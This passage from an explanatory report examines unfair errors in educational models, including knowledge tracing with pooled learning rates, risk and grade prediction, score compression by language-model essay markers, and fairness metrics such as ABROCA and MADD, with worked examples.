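All of these numbers come from simulated students, and the researchers chose how much those students differed in speed. A 2023 study by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues suggests that real differences are smaller. They fitted an additive factor model with individual learning rates to 27 datasets from nearly 7,000 learners. According to the summary of their results in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), a student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needs about 13 exercises to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. For learning rate, a student at the 25th percentile needs about 8 exercises and one at the 75th needs about 7. The gap in learning rate between those percentiles is 0.018, roughly a third of the 0.05 that separated Doroudi and Brunskill's gradual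 learners.

*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* supports the finding with data from over 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in college chemistry, where students' initial knowledge varies widely but their learning rate is nearly independent of how well prepared they are in mathematics.

However, Lee and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that students learn at such similar speeds. Tutoring software stops giving exercises to students who do well, so fast learners leave shorter records than slow ones. When Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the datasets, using only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. The true spread in learning rates is therefore uncertain, and 5.5% is not a reliable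 estimate for a real class.

Even if all students learned at the same speed, pooling would still cause errors because students start with different amounts of knowledge. A student who starts with no knowledge and learns at the pooled rate has a 0.91 chance of knowing the skill after four right answers, not the pooled estimate of 0.97. Corbett and colleagues identified both initial knowledge and learning speed as causes of such errors from the beginning.

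### Equal AUC, unequal tutoring

Researchers often judge these models by the AUC of their predictions, and Tschiatschek and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They simulated 400 students learning 20 skills, split into two equal groups. One group learned slowly and guessed well, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.4. The other had a learning rate of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.2.

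A single BKT model was almost perfectly fair as measured by AUC, which was 0.672 for the slower group and 0.673 for the faster one. But when the model controlled how long students practiced, the slower group learned 29% of the skills and the faster group 75%. With the true parameters for each group, both learned about 96%, although the AUCs were further apart, at 0.739 for the slower group and 0.671 for the faster one.

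The model with equal AUCs had a learning rate of 0.65, so it assumed that most students learn a skill from a single exercise. The slower group needed 308 exercises, but the model ended their practice after about 61. AUC didn't reflect this because it measures only ranking, while the decision to stop depends on whether L is accurate. Tschiatschek and colleagues constructed this example, so it doesn't show how often such models occur, but it does show that equal AUCs don't guarantee equal tutoring.

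### Weak readers in a mathematics tutor

Evidence from real students comes from MATHia, a mathematics tutor that uses BKT and serves over 500,000 US students. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (2025), Stinar, Lee and colleagues analyzed data from 8,549 students in one school district over two school years. They had no reading scores, so they used an existing model to estimate reading ability from students' behavior in MATHia's introductory lesson, and classed the lowest quarter as "emerging readers".

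The model overestimated emerging readers and underestimated the other students, as Corbett and Anderson had described. In 2021–22, emerging readers got 68.7% of first answers right and the model predicted 70.8%, while the others got 77.6% right and the model predicted 75.2%. The gaps were smaller the following year, when predictions were 0.6 points too high for emerging readers and 1.5 points too low for the others. The size of the typical prediction error did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the usual measure squares each error, so it does not show whether predictions were too high or too low.

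Stinar and colleagues also describe the model as slightly biased toward predicting lower knowledge for emerging readers, because its predictions for them were lower than for other students. This is misleading, since emerging readers did get fewer answers right and the model predicted a smaller gap than the real one. The greater concern for these students is that the tutor will move them on too soon.

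Averaging over all skills also hid large differences between them. The model's predictions for the two groups differed by 1 point on a skill involving geometric transformations, 17 points on identifying units and 26 on applying exponents. Predictions were lower for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills. These gaps don't prove that the model is wrong, since emerging readers may really have had more trouble with exponents, but they do show which skills to check. A student may know the mathematics but misunderstand the question, and BKT can't distinguish this from not knowing the mathematics.

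Stinar and colleagues weighted students differently in training, depending on their group and results, but this changed almost nothing. They suggest adding reading as a separate skill on steps that require a lot of reading, which seems more promising.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural knowledge-tracing model doesn't need a fixed learning rate, because it can learn from many students' histories which patterns of answers go with fast or slow progress. But a model can predict answers fairly well and still choose exercises badly. When Tschiatschek and colleagues used one to choose exercises for simulated students, slow learners learned 8% of the skills and fast learners 10%. The model kept returning to the same skill, and had apparently learned little more than that right answers become more common over time.

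Better accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness either. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained four neural models on 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. All four ranked poorer students' answers less accurately. The most accurate model, which also estimates the difficulty of each question, had the largest gap. Its AUC was 2.3 points lower for poorer students, compared with 1.8 points lower in the other three. Removing the difficulty estimates eliminated both the extra accuracy and the extra gap. As in MATHia, the differences were much larger on some skills than on average. Dang and colleagues tested the models' predictions, but not whether the students got too little practice.

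Tutors built on large language models often have no explicit estimate of a student's mastery, and solving a problem is a different task from predicting how a particular student will answer it, as *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) points out. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, with a neural knowledge-tracing model on ASSISTments data. Without special training, Llama had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.83 for the specialized model. It identified 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. (The paper labels these figures "high performer" and "low performer", but they match its overall accuracy if they refer to right and wrong answers.) A tutor that expects nearly every answer to be right will overlook struggling students.

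Training Llama on student records for almost 200 hours raised its AUC to 0.77, and it identified 64% of the wrong answers, the same share as the specialized model. Its estimates still moved in the wrong direction in 45% of updates, for example by falling after a right answer. Hooshyar and colleagues present the specialized model as stable by comparison, but its updates went the wrong way almost as often, 41% of the time. Some of these updates may be harmless, since a student can learn from an exercise they got wrong. BKT can raise its estimate after a wrong answer for this reason.

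Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found a similar difference on Eedi data. Three specialized models predicted about 72% to 73% of answers correctly. GPT-4o-mini reached 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 66.5%, the same as predicting that every answer will be right. A language model with only a billion parameters reached 71% after training on student answers. All the language models in these two comparisons are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do with a student's full history. They do show that a tutor's fluent explanations are no evidence that it has an accurate estimate of what the student knows. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), the real test is whether the tutor's estimate of the student changes what it does next.

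### Individual parameters or a higher threshold?

A higher threshold is easy to introduce and doesn't require knowing who learns slowly. In the worked example, raising the pooled model's threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 would require a fifth right answer, which is enough for slow learners too. The change mainly disadvantages fast learners. Tschiatschek and colleagues took a model that assumed everyone learned fast and raised its threshold to 0.998. Slow learners then learned 95% of 20 skills instead of 64%, but fast learners had to do 175 exercises instead of 121.

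More practice on one skill also leaves less time for others. Stinar and colleagues cite work by Prihar and colleagues, who found that students learned significantly more when the threshold was lower, because the benefit of covering more topics outweighed the loss from learning each one less thoroughly. It is also hard to know in advance how strict to be. Doroudi and Brunskill mention that Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found that among students who had answered ten questions in a row correctly, those who had needed more questions to get there were still more likely to miss the next one.

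Individual parameters avoid much of this waste if the tutor can estimate them. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a version of BKT that starts without assuming a student is a slow or fast learner, then shifts toward whichever fits the student's answers better. Both groups learned about 97% of 20 skills. Slow learners needed 493 exercises and fast learners needed 120, compared with the 170 that the pooled model had given fast learners. The new version also worked reasonably well for medium-speed students, who learned 94% of the skills although it had not been built for them.

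On the first skill, though, the individualized model was no better than the pooled model for slow learners, because it had too few answers to estimate their speed. It also assumes that a student learns every skill at the same speed, which may well be untrue of a weak reader in a mathematics course. If the underlying model of learning is wrong, individual parameters may not narrow the gap.

Tutoring software should therefore use a stricter mastery threshold for a student's first few skills, and for skills that later topics depend on, and relax it as evidence about the student builds up. It should also bring back "mastered" skills in later exercises, as Corbett and colleagues proposed in 1994. If a student then gets them wrong, the software can resume practice, whether it misjudged mastery because of a wrong learning rate, lucky guesses or a mistaken model of how people learn.

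## How large are the errors for weak and strong students in practice?

Language models that mark essays tend to give weak essays marks that are too high and strong essays marks that are too low, often by enough to change a student's grade. Models that predict grades or risk from school records also misjudge some weak and strong students, but the evidence is more mixed and depends heavily on whether researchers sort students by final results, earlier marks or some other label.

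### Risk in the first term of college

Colleges that want to help struggling students from the first weeks have little data besides application records and placement tests. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues used such data to predict which of 2,457 new students at a private Japanese university would finish their first term with a grade average below 2.0 out of 4. About 19% did. The researchers called students "at risk" if they met at least two of four conditions: being male, studying in a department where low grades were common, being admitted for sporting or cultural talent, and coming from a low-ranked high school. Of the 315 at-risk students, 42% had a low average, compared with 16% of the others.

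They tried three kinds of model, first with the basic data and then with 33 more measures of skills such as planning, teamwork and coping with stress. The added measures came from a test that all new students took in their first month. The table gives the AUC within each group.

| Model | At-risk, basic data | Others, basic data | At-risk, 33 added measures | Others, 33 added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
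| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Yanagiura and colleagues conclude that such models predict less well for at-risk students. The gap is small, though, and the random forest predicted better for at-risk students than for the others. They set the random forest aside because its probabilities were poorly calibrated, but that doesn't affect its AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks students. A better reason to discount its AUC is that it ranked the other students, 87% of the total, much less well than the other two models did. With only the basic data, the random forest was still the best of the three at ranking at-risk students.

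How the researchers defined the group may also explain part of the gap. At-risk students mostly share the features that the models use to tell students apart, such as being male or coming from a low-ranked school, so the models have less information for ranking students within the group.

The calibration results are more worrying. With logistic regression and XGBoost, at-risk students with low predicted risk got low grades more often than predicted. Apart from belonging to the at-risk group, these students had little in their records to suggest trouble, so a college that contacted only students with high predicted risk would have missed them. The 33 measures raised both models' AUC by one to four points, but the gap between the groups hardly changed, and the models still underestimated the risk for the same kind of student.

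One reason may be that at-risk students had worse grades than the others but scored higher on the skills test, 2.79 against 2.60 on a five-point scale. Yanagiura and colleagues suggest that student athletes may be very persistent but apply that persistence to training. A persistence test can't detect this, but a record of training hours might.

All of this evidence about weak students is indirect, because more than half of the at-risk group did not get low grades, and roughly 340 of the 470 students with low grades were outside the group.

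### Children whose reading falls back

Shangguan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Early Childhood Reading Performance Prediction*, grouped students by their actual outcomes. They had data on 6,916 first-graders in 44 US schools, some of whom received extra reading instruction. For two skills, recognizing common words and sounding out unfamiliar ones, the models predicted whether a child would improve more over the school year than the average child with ordinary teaching.

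In schools left out of its training data, the best model was right about 67% of the time both on recognizing words and on sounding them out. For children at risk of reading difficulties, it did almost as well on recognizing words but was right 64% of the time on sounding them out. The difference was larger among children who received extra instruction, where the model was right about 77% of the time overall on each skill but 72% to 73% of the time for those at risk. Shangguan and colleagues suggest that at-risk children are harder to predict because their difficulties vary and overlap, and include language barriers and learning disabilities.

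They then divided the children into five groups by how much their reading had changed. The model did better for children who had made the most progress than for those who had fallen back, especially on sounding out words. The researchers suggest investigating imbalance among kinds of students as a possible cause. The model may instead have simply leaned toward predicting progress. Such a model would be right about most children who progress and wrong about most who don't, even if it could barely tell them apart. Either way, a teacher who relied on it would tend to miss the children who most needed attention.

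### Yes-or-no questions are hardest to predict for average students

In *Archetypes or ability?*, a study of mathematics exams, Mawdsley, Quilter and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern, with the smallest errors for high and low scorers and the largest for students in the middle. They used question-by-question results from 119,034 British students who took practice papers for the GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16. They counted each answer as a pass or a fail and predicted it from the student's other answers in the same exam. All their main models were right about 77% or 78% of the time.

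This follows largely from predicting yes-or-no results. The researchers measured error by log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a strong student has a 95% chance of passing a question, and the model knows this. If the student passes, the log loss is 0.05, and if the student fails, it is 3.00. The average is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20.

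Even a model that predicts every student's chance of passing exactly has a higher log loss for average students than for weak or strong ones, because average students' results are less certain. For a student with a 5% or 95% chance of passing, the model's average log loss is about 0.20. For a student with a 50% chance, it is 0.69 whether the student passes or fails, which is over three times as high.

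The models in the study were well calibrated, so their higher error for average students is weak evidence that they were unfair to those students. But the error does limit how schools can use the models. Mawdsley and colleagues warn that software using such a model to choose suitably difficult questions would choose less well for average students.

The finding is also consistent with the errors that other models make at the extremes. Mawdsley and colleagues grouped students by their scores on the rest of the exam, and the models used those same scores to make their predictions. A calibrated model looks right on average when students are grouped this way, but not when they are grouped by their actual results.

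The task was also unusually easy, because a student's answers to nineteen questions are a good basis for predicting the twentieth on the same exam. A model given only the student's average on the other questions was right 76.9% of the time. A model that also accounted for different types of student, such as those strong in some topics and weak in others, was right 77.6% of the time.

### A-level grades from results two years earlier

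Predicting later exams is much harder. *Grade Expectations* (Anders, Dilnot and colleagues, 2020) used GCSE results to predict grades at A-level, the exams that English students take at about 18 to enter university. The models predicted about one pupil in four correctly, modestly better than teachers did. They were more accurate for pupils who had taken GCSEs in related subjects. They were more likely to underpredict high achievers at non-selective state schools than those at selective or private schools.

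*Grade expectations* (Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues, 2022), the published version, adds that the models underpredicted the grades of pupils of low socioeconomic status. It suggests that these pupils and high achievers at state schools have more volatile school careers. That may be true, but shrinkage toward the mean could also produce much of this pattern. A pupil who gets top A-level grades after middling GCSEs will almost always have done better than predicted. Such pupils are probably more common at non-selective schools, since selective schools mostly admit children with strong earlier results.

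The error matters because British students normally apply to university with predicted grades, so a strong pupil with a low prediction may miss an offer or never apply. In University College London's press release, *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (2020), Wyness nevertheless rejected the idea of replacing teachers' predictions with computer ones, and argued that the country should reconsider its use of predicted grades. This seems right, given that neither method is accurate for most pupils. The data are old, however, as they cover pupils who took their A-levels in 2008. (The paper appeared in the summer of 2020, when England had cancelled its exams.)

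### Language models give middling marks

Score compression means that a grader's marks are too close together, so weak essays are marked too high and strong ones too low. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology degree essays from three British universities. Essays that examiners had marked at 75 out of 100, a solid first-class mark, got several points less from every model on average, and essays marked at 50 got several points more. Models and examiners agreed most closely on essays in the upper 50s and low 60s.

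The models chose the right one of five degree classes for about 44% of the 761 essays. They were right for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan, which supplied 456 of the essays and had the widest range of marks. Marks at Cambridge covered the narrowest range, so a grader that gives everyone a middling mark will often be right there. The higher accuracy at Cambridge therefore doesn't show that the models understood those essays better.

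In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues compared the same three models, on 153 of the essays, with a baseline that gives every student the average mark. The baseline's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 7 points at two of the universities and 11.4 at the other. The best of 81 combinations of model and prompt reduced these errors to 5.8, 6.4 and 9.7. The worst combinations had errors of 10.2 to 13.9 and were less accurate than the baseline. The improvements are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same essays on which they measured the errors.

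Some of the prompts included the expected distribution of marks, and some also warned the model that language models tend to compress scores. The best prompt at two of the universities contained this warning, while the best prompt at the third had neither the warning nor the distribution. Corsi and colleagues report the size of the errors but not the spread of the marks, so it is unclear how much the warning reduces compression.

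*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger compression. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays chosen to cover a wide range of marks. The analysis implies that the models would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked at 80. The models' marks rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point from the human marker. The estimates at these extremes are rough because very few essays had marks below 50 or above 80. But differences on individual essays were also large, ranging from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it.

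Kay and colleagues conclude that the models may broadly distinguish better essays from weaker ones but compress the range of marks. This is generous, since the models gave nearly the same mark to two essays that human markers had placed 30 points apart. The researchers also gave the models human marks as a guide, in one version with the examiners' comments. This brought some average marks closer to the human ones, but the gains were modest and inconsistent. The models kept more of the spread in the human marks when they had only the essay and the rubric, the written description of what each mark requires.

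### Ratings of 1,000 school essays

The broadest comparison, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), used 18 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to score 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The models received the official rubric but no example essays. They gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1.

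About 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The typical model matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that humans had scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of the 79 essays that humans had scored 1. The average of 4.00 is less certain than it looks because only ten essays had a human score of 6. But all 18 models compressed their scores toward the middle of the scale, and larger or newer models were not reliably better.

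Some stronger models may do better. Rangel and Davalos also tested four Claude models on 50 of the essays. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error. The best open-weight model reached 0.60 on all 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 on the 50, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. With so few essays, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85. A sample of 50 would also typically contain only three or four essays that humans scored 5 or 6, too few to show whether the model recognizes excellent writing.

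Essay length explains some of the disagreement. Human scores rose steeply with length, while the models' scores rose much less. The typical model overrated the shortest fifth of essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. Similarly, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that GPT and Llama models gave higher scores than humans did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors.

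The University of Cambridge team, however, found that its models gave too much weight to length, vocabulary and complicated sentences. The findings probably differ because the human markers did. School raters may reward a student for writing more, while university examiners expect everyone to write at length and look for a good argument. A model that is too sensitive to length compared with one group of markers may therefore not be so in another school.

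### An average error of zero can hide compression

If a model gives two points too many to a weak essay and two too few to a strong one, its average error over the two is zero. Kimi-K2.6, one of the models Rangel and Davalos tested, scored essays on average only 0.01 points lower than humans did, but it compressed the range of scores, as the other models did. In the bioscience study, GPT-4o's average mark when given only the rubric was 1.2 points above the human average, a difference that could be due to chance.

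The clearest example is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed trained Google's Gemma 3 model on 480 human-scored essays, then tested it on 12,100 others from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. TOEFL raters had placed each of the 12,100 essays in a low, medium or high band.

| Human band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
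|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1,330 essays) | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Medium (6,568) | 4.1% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| High (4,202) | 0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

The model rated 1,285 essays too high and 1,402 too low. These errors almost cancel, leaving an average error of about a hundredth of a band. But the model rated 42% of the weakest essays too high and 27% of the strongest too low. The overall agreement of 78% with the human bands also obscures these errors, because more than half of the essays were in the medium band.

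A school can detect compression by calculating the average error separately for essays with low, middling and high human marks. It can also compare the spread of the model's marks with that of the human marks. If the model's marks cover a much narrower range, many students at the top or bottom have probably received the wrong mark.

### Strong writers from East Asia and weak writers from Europe

The TOEFL errors also differed by first language. Among high-band essays, the model gave the right band to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers, lowering nearly half of the Japanese speakers' essays to medium. Among low-band essays, it placed 52% of those by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish in a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

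Both differences arise because, within each band, the model scored European essays 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than East Asian ones, on a scale that goes up to 5. This pushed the scores of strong East Asian writers down toward the middle and those of weak European writers up.

Gayed found that the 480 training essays could not explain the difference. The training set had similar numbers of essays by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), yet the model scored Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher. Chinese speakers had written 83 of the training essays, the most of any group in the test, and the model also scored them lower than average. Adding essays by East Asian writers may therefore not help.

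Gayed offers two other explanations. The model may react to features that come from a writer's first language but do not affect the quality of the writing. Or the European essays may really be better within each band, since a high-band essay could have a human score anywhere from 4 to 5. The public data give only the band, so the study cannot settle the question.

Ranking the eleven languages by how generously the model scored them gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of essays in the high band, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. German is first in both rankings, with 61% of its essays in the high band, and Japanese, with 17%, is last or joint last in both. The rankings would be similar if writers from groups with better results were also nearer the top of each band. Real differences in quality are therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gap, although a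 model biased toward the same groups could produce a similar order. A second human score for a sample of these essays would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Human marks are unreliable too

All these studies treat the human mark as correct, but human markers often disagree. Kay and colleagues note that marks for the same essay can differ substantially between markers, and in their study only one academic marked each essay. An essay with an exceptionally high mark is more likely than others to have had a generous marker. A second marker would on average give it a lower mark, so one human's scores also appear compressed when compared with another's.

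The school essays allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.745, and the average score in the sample was 2.94. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a second rater would on average give an essay scored 6 by the first

2.94 + 0.745 × (6 − 2.94) = 5.2.

An essay that the first rater scored 1 would get about 1.5 from a second rater. The models gave these essays 2.15, and gave those at the high end 4.00. Human inconsistency could therefore explain about two-fifths of the gap at each end, and the rest comes from the models pulling scores toward the middle. The human share is probably smaller if the official scores already combine several people's judgments.

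Comparing a model with the average of several markers' scores would reduce this problem, and Kay and colleagues recommend using a consensus mark. Having a second person mark some of the essays would also help by showing a school how far apart two qualified humans would be.

### Why models compress without learning from a skewed class

Rangel and Davalos gave their language models a rubric but no scored essays, so the shortage of excellent essays in the sample cannot have taught the models to avoid high scores. The models' compression of scores does the same harm as the errors of a grade-prediction model trained on few strong students, but its cause is partly different. Gayed's model did learn from human scores, so the mix of scores in its training essays may have contributed to its compression.

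The wording of rubrics may be one cause. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics often separate the top marks only by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". An experienced examiner has read enough essays to know what these words mean at a particular university, but a language model has not. Rangel and Davalos also suggest that rubrics give the least guidance at the extremes. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested its explanation by rewriting the rubric. A model may also have learned from its general training text that most marks are middling.

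The other cause is a lack of information, which also affects grade models. A grader minimizes its average squared error when the spread of its marks equals the human spread times the correlation between its marks and the human ones. In the test of school essays, the typical model's scores had a correlation of about 0.53 with human scores and 0.62 times the human spread. By this standard its scores were, if anything, slightly too spread out. The model could not identify excellent essays reliably enough to give high scores without risking larger errors.

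### Does rescaling the scores help?

Rescaling can restore the spread of a model's scores, but it doesn't make the model better at ranking the essays. Like stretching grade predictions, it also raises the average squared error. With a correlation of 0.53, scores stretched to the human spread would have an error of 2(1 − 0.53), or 0.94, times the variance of the human scores, barely better than giving every essay the average score. With the smaller spread that minimizes the error, it would be 1 − 0.53², or 0.72, times the variance.

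Rangel and Davalos tested a more flexible kind of rescaling. They used 100 human-scored essays to find five cut-points that turn a model's output into a score from 1 to 6, then applied these to the remaining essays. They also tried averaging the three best models, and adding essay length. In the table, "strong" essays have a human score of 5 or 6, and "weak" ones a human score of 1.

| Method | Strong essays given 5 or 6 | Weak essays given 1 | Essays wrong by two points or more | Kappa |
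|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, no rescaling | 9% | 21% | 6.6% | 0.58 |
| Best model, rescaled | 53% | 54% | 19.6% | 0.54 |
| Three best models, rescaled | 49% | 52% | 10.2% | 0.62 |
| Essay length alone | 58% | 35% | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| Three best models and length | 71% | 45% | 3.2% | 0.76 |

Rescaling a single model's scores identified many more of the strong and weak essays, but it tripled the share of large errors. This is partly because the model gives whole-number scores, which leave few places to put the cut-points. Averaging three models helped somewhat. Adding essay length worked best, raising agreement to the level seen between two human raters.

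Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, rather than capacity, limits the models, but their results only partly support this. If calibration were the whole problem, rescaling alone would have solved it. Instead, the large improvement came from adding length, which provides separate information about how these raters score.

Length is also a risky thing to reward. In one of their fitted formulas, the combined score is

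−6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words).

Doubling an essay's length while the models' scores stay the same adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96 points, to its predicted score. Students would quickly learn to pad their essays, and those who write short but excellent ones would lose out. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter to students. The formula also works less well on some new topics. When they fitted it on six topics and tested it on a seventh, average agreement was 0.74, but on the topic with the longest essays, adding length made the scores worse than the best model's own.

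Training a model on human-scored essays seems more promising than stretching its scores. In earlier work that Rangel and Davalos cite, models trained this way on the same collection of essays reached a kappa of 0.78 to 0.80. But training doesn't necessarily remove compression, as Gayed's results show, so a school would still have to check the weakest and strongest essays separately.

For now, the safest use of AI marking is as a second opinion. The University of Cambridge team proposes that a human should decide every mark, and that a large difference from the AI's mark could prompt another look. Because the AI's marks are compressed toward the middle, this check would mostly send back excellent and poor essays that the examiner had marked correctly. A university should first measure how much the AI's marks usually differ from human marks at each level, and then review an essay only when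 the difference is unusual for that level. Otherwise, examiners might give marks closer to the middle to avoid the extra work, which would again disadvantage the best students.

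## How can a model be checked for unfair errors?

To check a model for unfair errors, an auditor compares its predictions with actual results for several groups of students whose data wasn't used to train it. The auditor should first establish how the school will use the score, then choose the groups and measures, and then work out how large a gap could arise by chance. The usual measures can't all be equal across groups that fail at different rates, so someone who picks a measure after seeing the results can often get the verdict they want.

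### What will the score decide?

The auditor should look first at false negatives if flagged students get a tutor, and at false positives if they are put on academic probation. A school with 50 places in a support program should check which 50 students the model ranks highest, because error rates at other cutoffs don't apply to its decision.

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, object to measures that depend on one fixed threshold, because a school may use the same predictions for several kinds of help. That is a good reason to test several thresholds before the school decides how to use the predictions. Once it has chosen a threshold, only the errors at that threshold affect students.

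The auditor also needs to compare the model with the rule it would replace, because a gap that looks bad on its own may be no larger than under that rule. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), a study of Danish college admissions, compares prediction models with the existing admission criteria. The two were about equally fair with respect to sex, social background and whether students were native Danes.

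### Which groups to compare

Race, sex, income, language and disability are obvious ways to group students for comparison. The auditor should also group them by earlier achievement, such as the bottom, middle and top thirds of last year's marks, because a model can be equally accurate for boys and girls overall while misjudging the weakest students of both sexes. Students with little recorded data should also form a separate group.

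Some problems appear only in combinations, such as girls who are still learning English. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, checked combinations among 5,856 students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia, and found that the models performed about equally well in all of them. But the data included only four Native American and seven non-binary students, and the researchers left out every combination with fewer than ten. That was sensible, since one unusual student could have decided the result, but the finding doesn't cover those students. (Equal AUCs can also hide unequal tutoring, as the simulations of slow and fast learners showed.)

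### Five measures on one example

Suppose a college has 1,000 day students and 1,000 evening students. Its model predicts that each student has either a 40% or a 5% risk of failing, and these risks are exactly right in both groups. The college flags every student with a 40% risk.

| | Day students | Evening students |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 40% | 200, of whom 80 fail | 500, of whom 200 fail |
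| Predicted risk 5% | 800, of whom 40 fail | 500, of whom 25 fail |
| False positive rate | 120/880 = 14% | 300/775 = 39% |
| False negative rate | 40/120 = 33% | 25/225 = 11% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average predicted risk of students who fail | 28% | 36% |

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If Y = 1 means that a student fails, Ŷ = 1 that the model flags the student, and a and b are the two groups, then

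P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group b), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The college's model is far from meeting equalized odds, with gaps of 25 points in false positives and 22 in false negatives. But a model can meet this condition and still predict poorly. Le Quy and colleagues trained six models on the records of 20,798 US law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. They rated AdaFair, a method designed for fairness, the fairest because its equalized-odds gap was zero. But its balanced accuracy (the average of the share it got right among those who passed and among those who failed) was 0.5. A model gets that score by giving everyone the same answer, and AdaFair had evidently predicted that everyone would pass.

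Calibration by group requires that, for every predicted risk s,

P(Y = 1 | risk s, group a) = P(Y = 1 | risk s, group b) = s.

The college's model is perfectly calibrated. However, a model can be calibrated with little information about individual students. If the college lost its evening students' records and assigned each of those students the group's average risk of 22.5%, the model would still be calibrated for the group, but it would flag none of the 225 who go on to fail.

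ABROCA, which Gardner and colleagues introduced, compares how well a model ranks students in each group. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the area under it. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_a(t) − ROC_b(t)| dt, with the false positive rate t running from 0 to 1.

Because ABROCA uses the absolute difference between the curves, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out when the curves cross. In the college example, the day curve is higher at low false positive rates and the evening curve at high ones, so the AUCs differ by only 0.014, while ABROCA is 0.10. ABROCA doesn't show for which group the model does worse, or at which thresholds. Doubling every evening student's predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave ABROCA unchanged. Gardner and colleagues also note that ABROCA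 can be reduced to zero by making some predictions partly random, so a low value is not worth pursuing for its own sake.

MADD measures how differently a model distributes its predicted probabilities in two groups. Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model "MADD"?*, define it as

MADD = Σ |d_a,k − d_b,k|,

where d_a,k is the share of group a whose predicted probability falls in bin k of a histogram. It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 2 for histograms that don't overlap. For the college it is |0.2 − 0.5| + |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.6.

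MADD does not use students' actual results. In a later paper on the metric, Verger and colleagues defend this by arguing that recorded results in education may carry hidden historical biases. The drawback is that even a model that predicted every result perfectly would have a MADD of 0.21 here, because more evening students actually fail. The value also depends on bin width. For example, risks of 31% and 39% count as the same in bins 10 points wide but as different in bins 1 point wide.

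ABROCA and MADD can give quite different results for the same change to a model. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, predicted results in an Open University course and compared disabled students with the rest. When they removed disability status from the models' inputs, ABROCA fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but MADD fell only from 0.59 to 0.32. The models then ranked students about equally well in both groups but still gave the groups noticeably different chances of passing.

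The last measure is the score difference at an equal true level. For students with the same actual result y, it is

D(y) = average score in group a − average score in group b.

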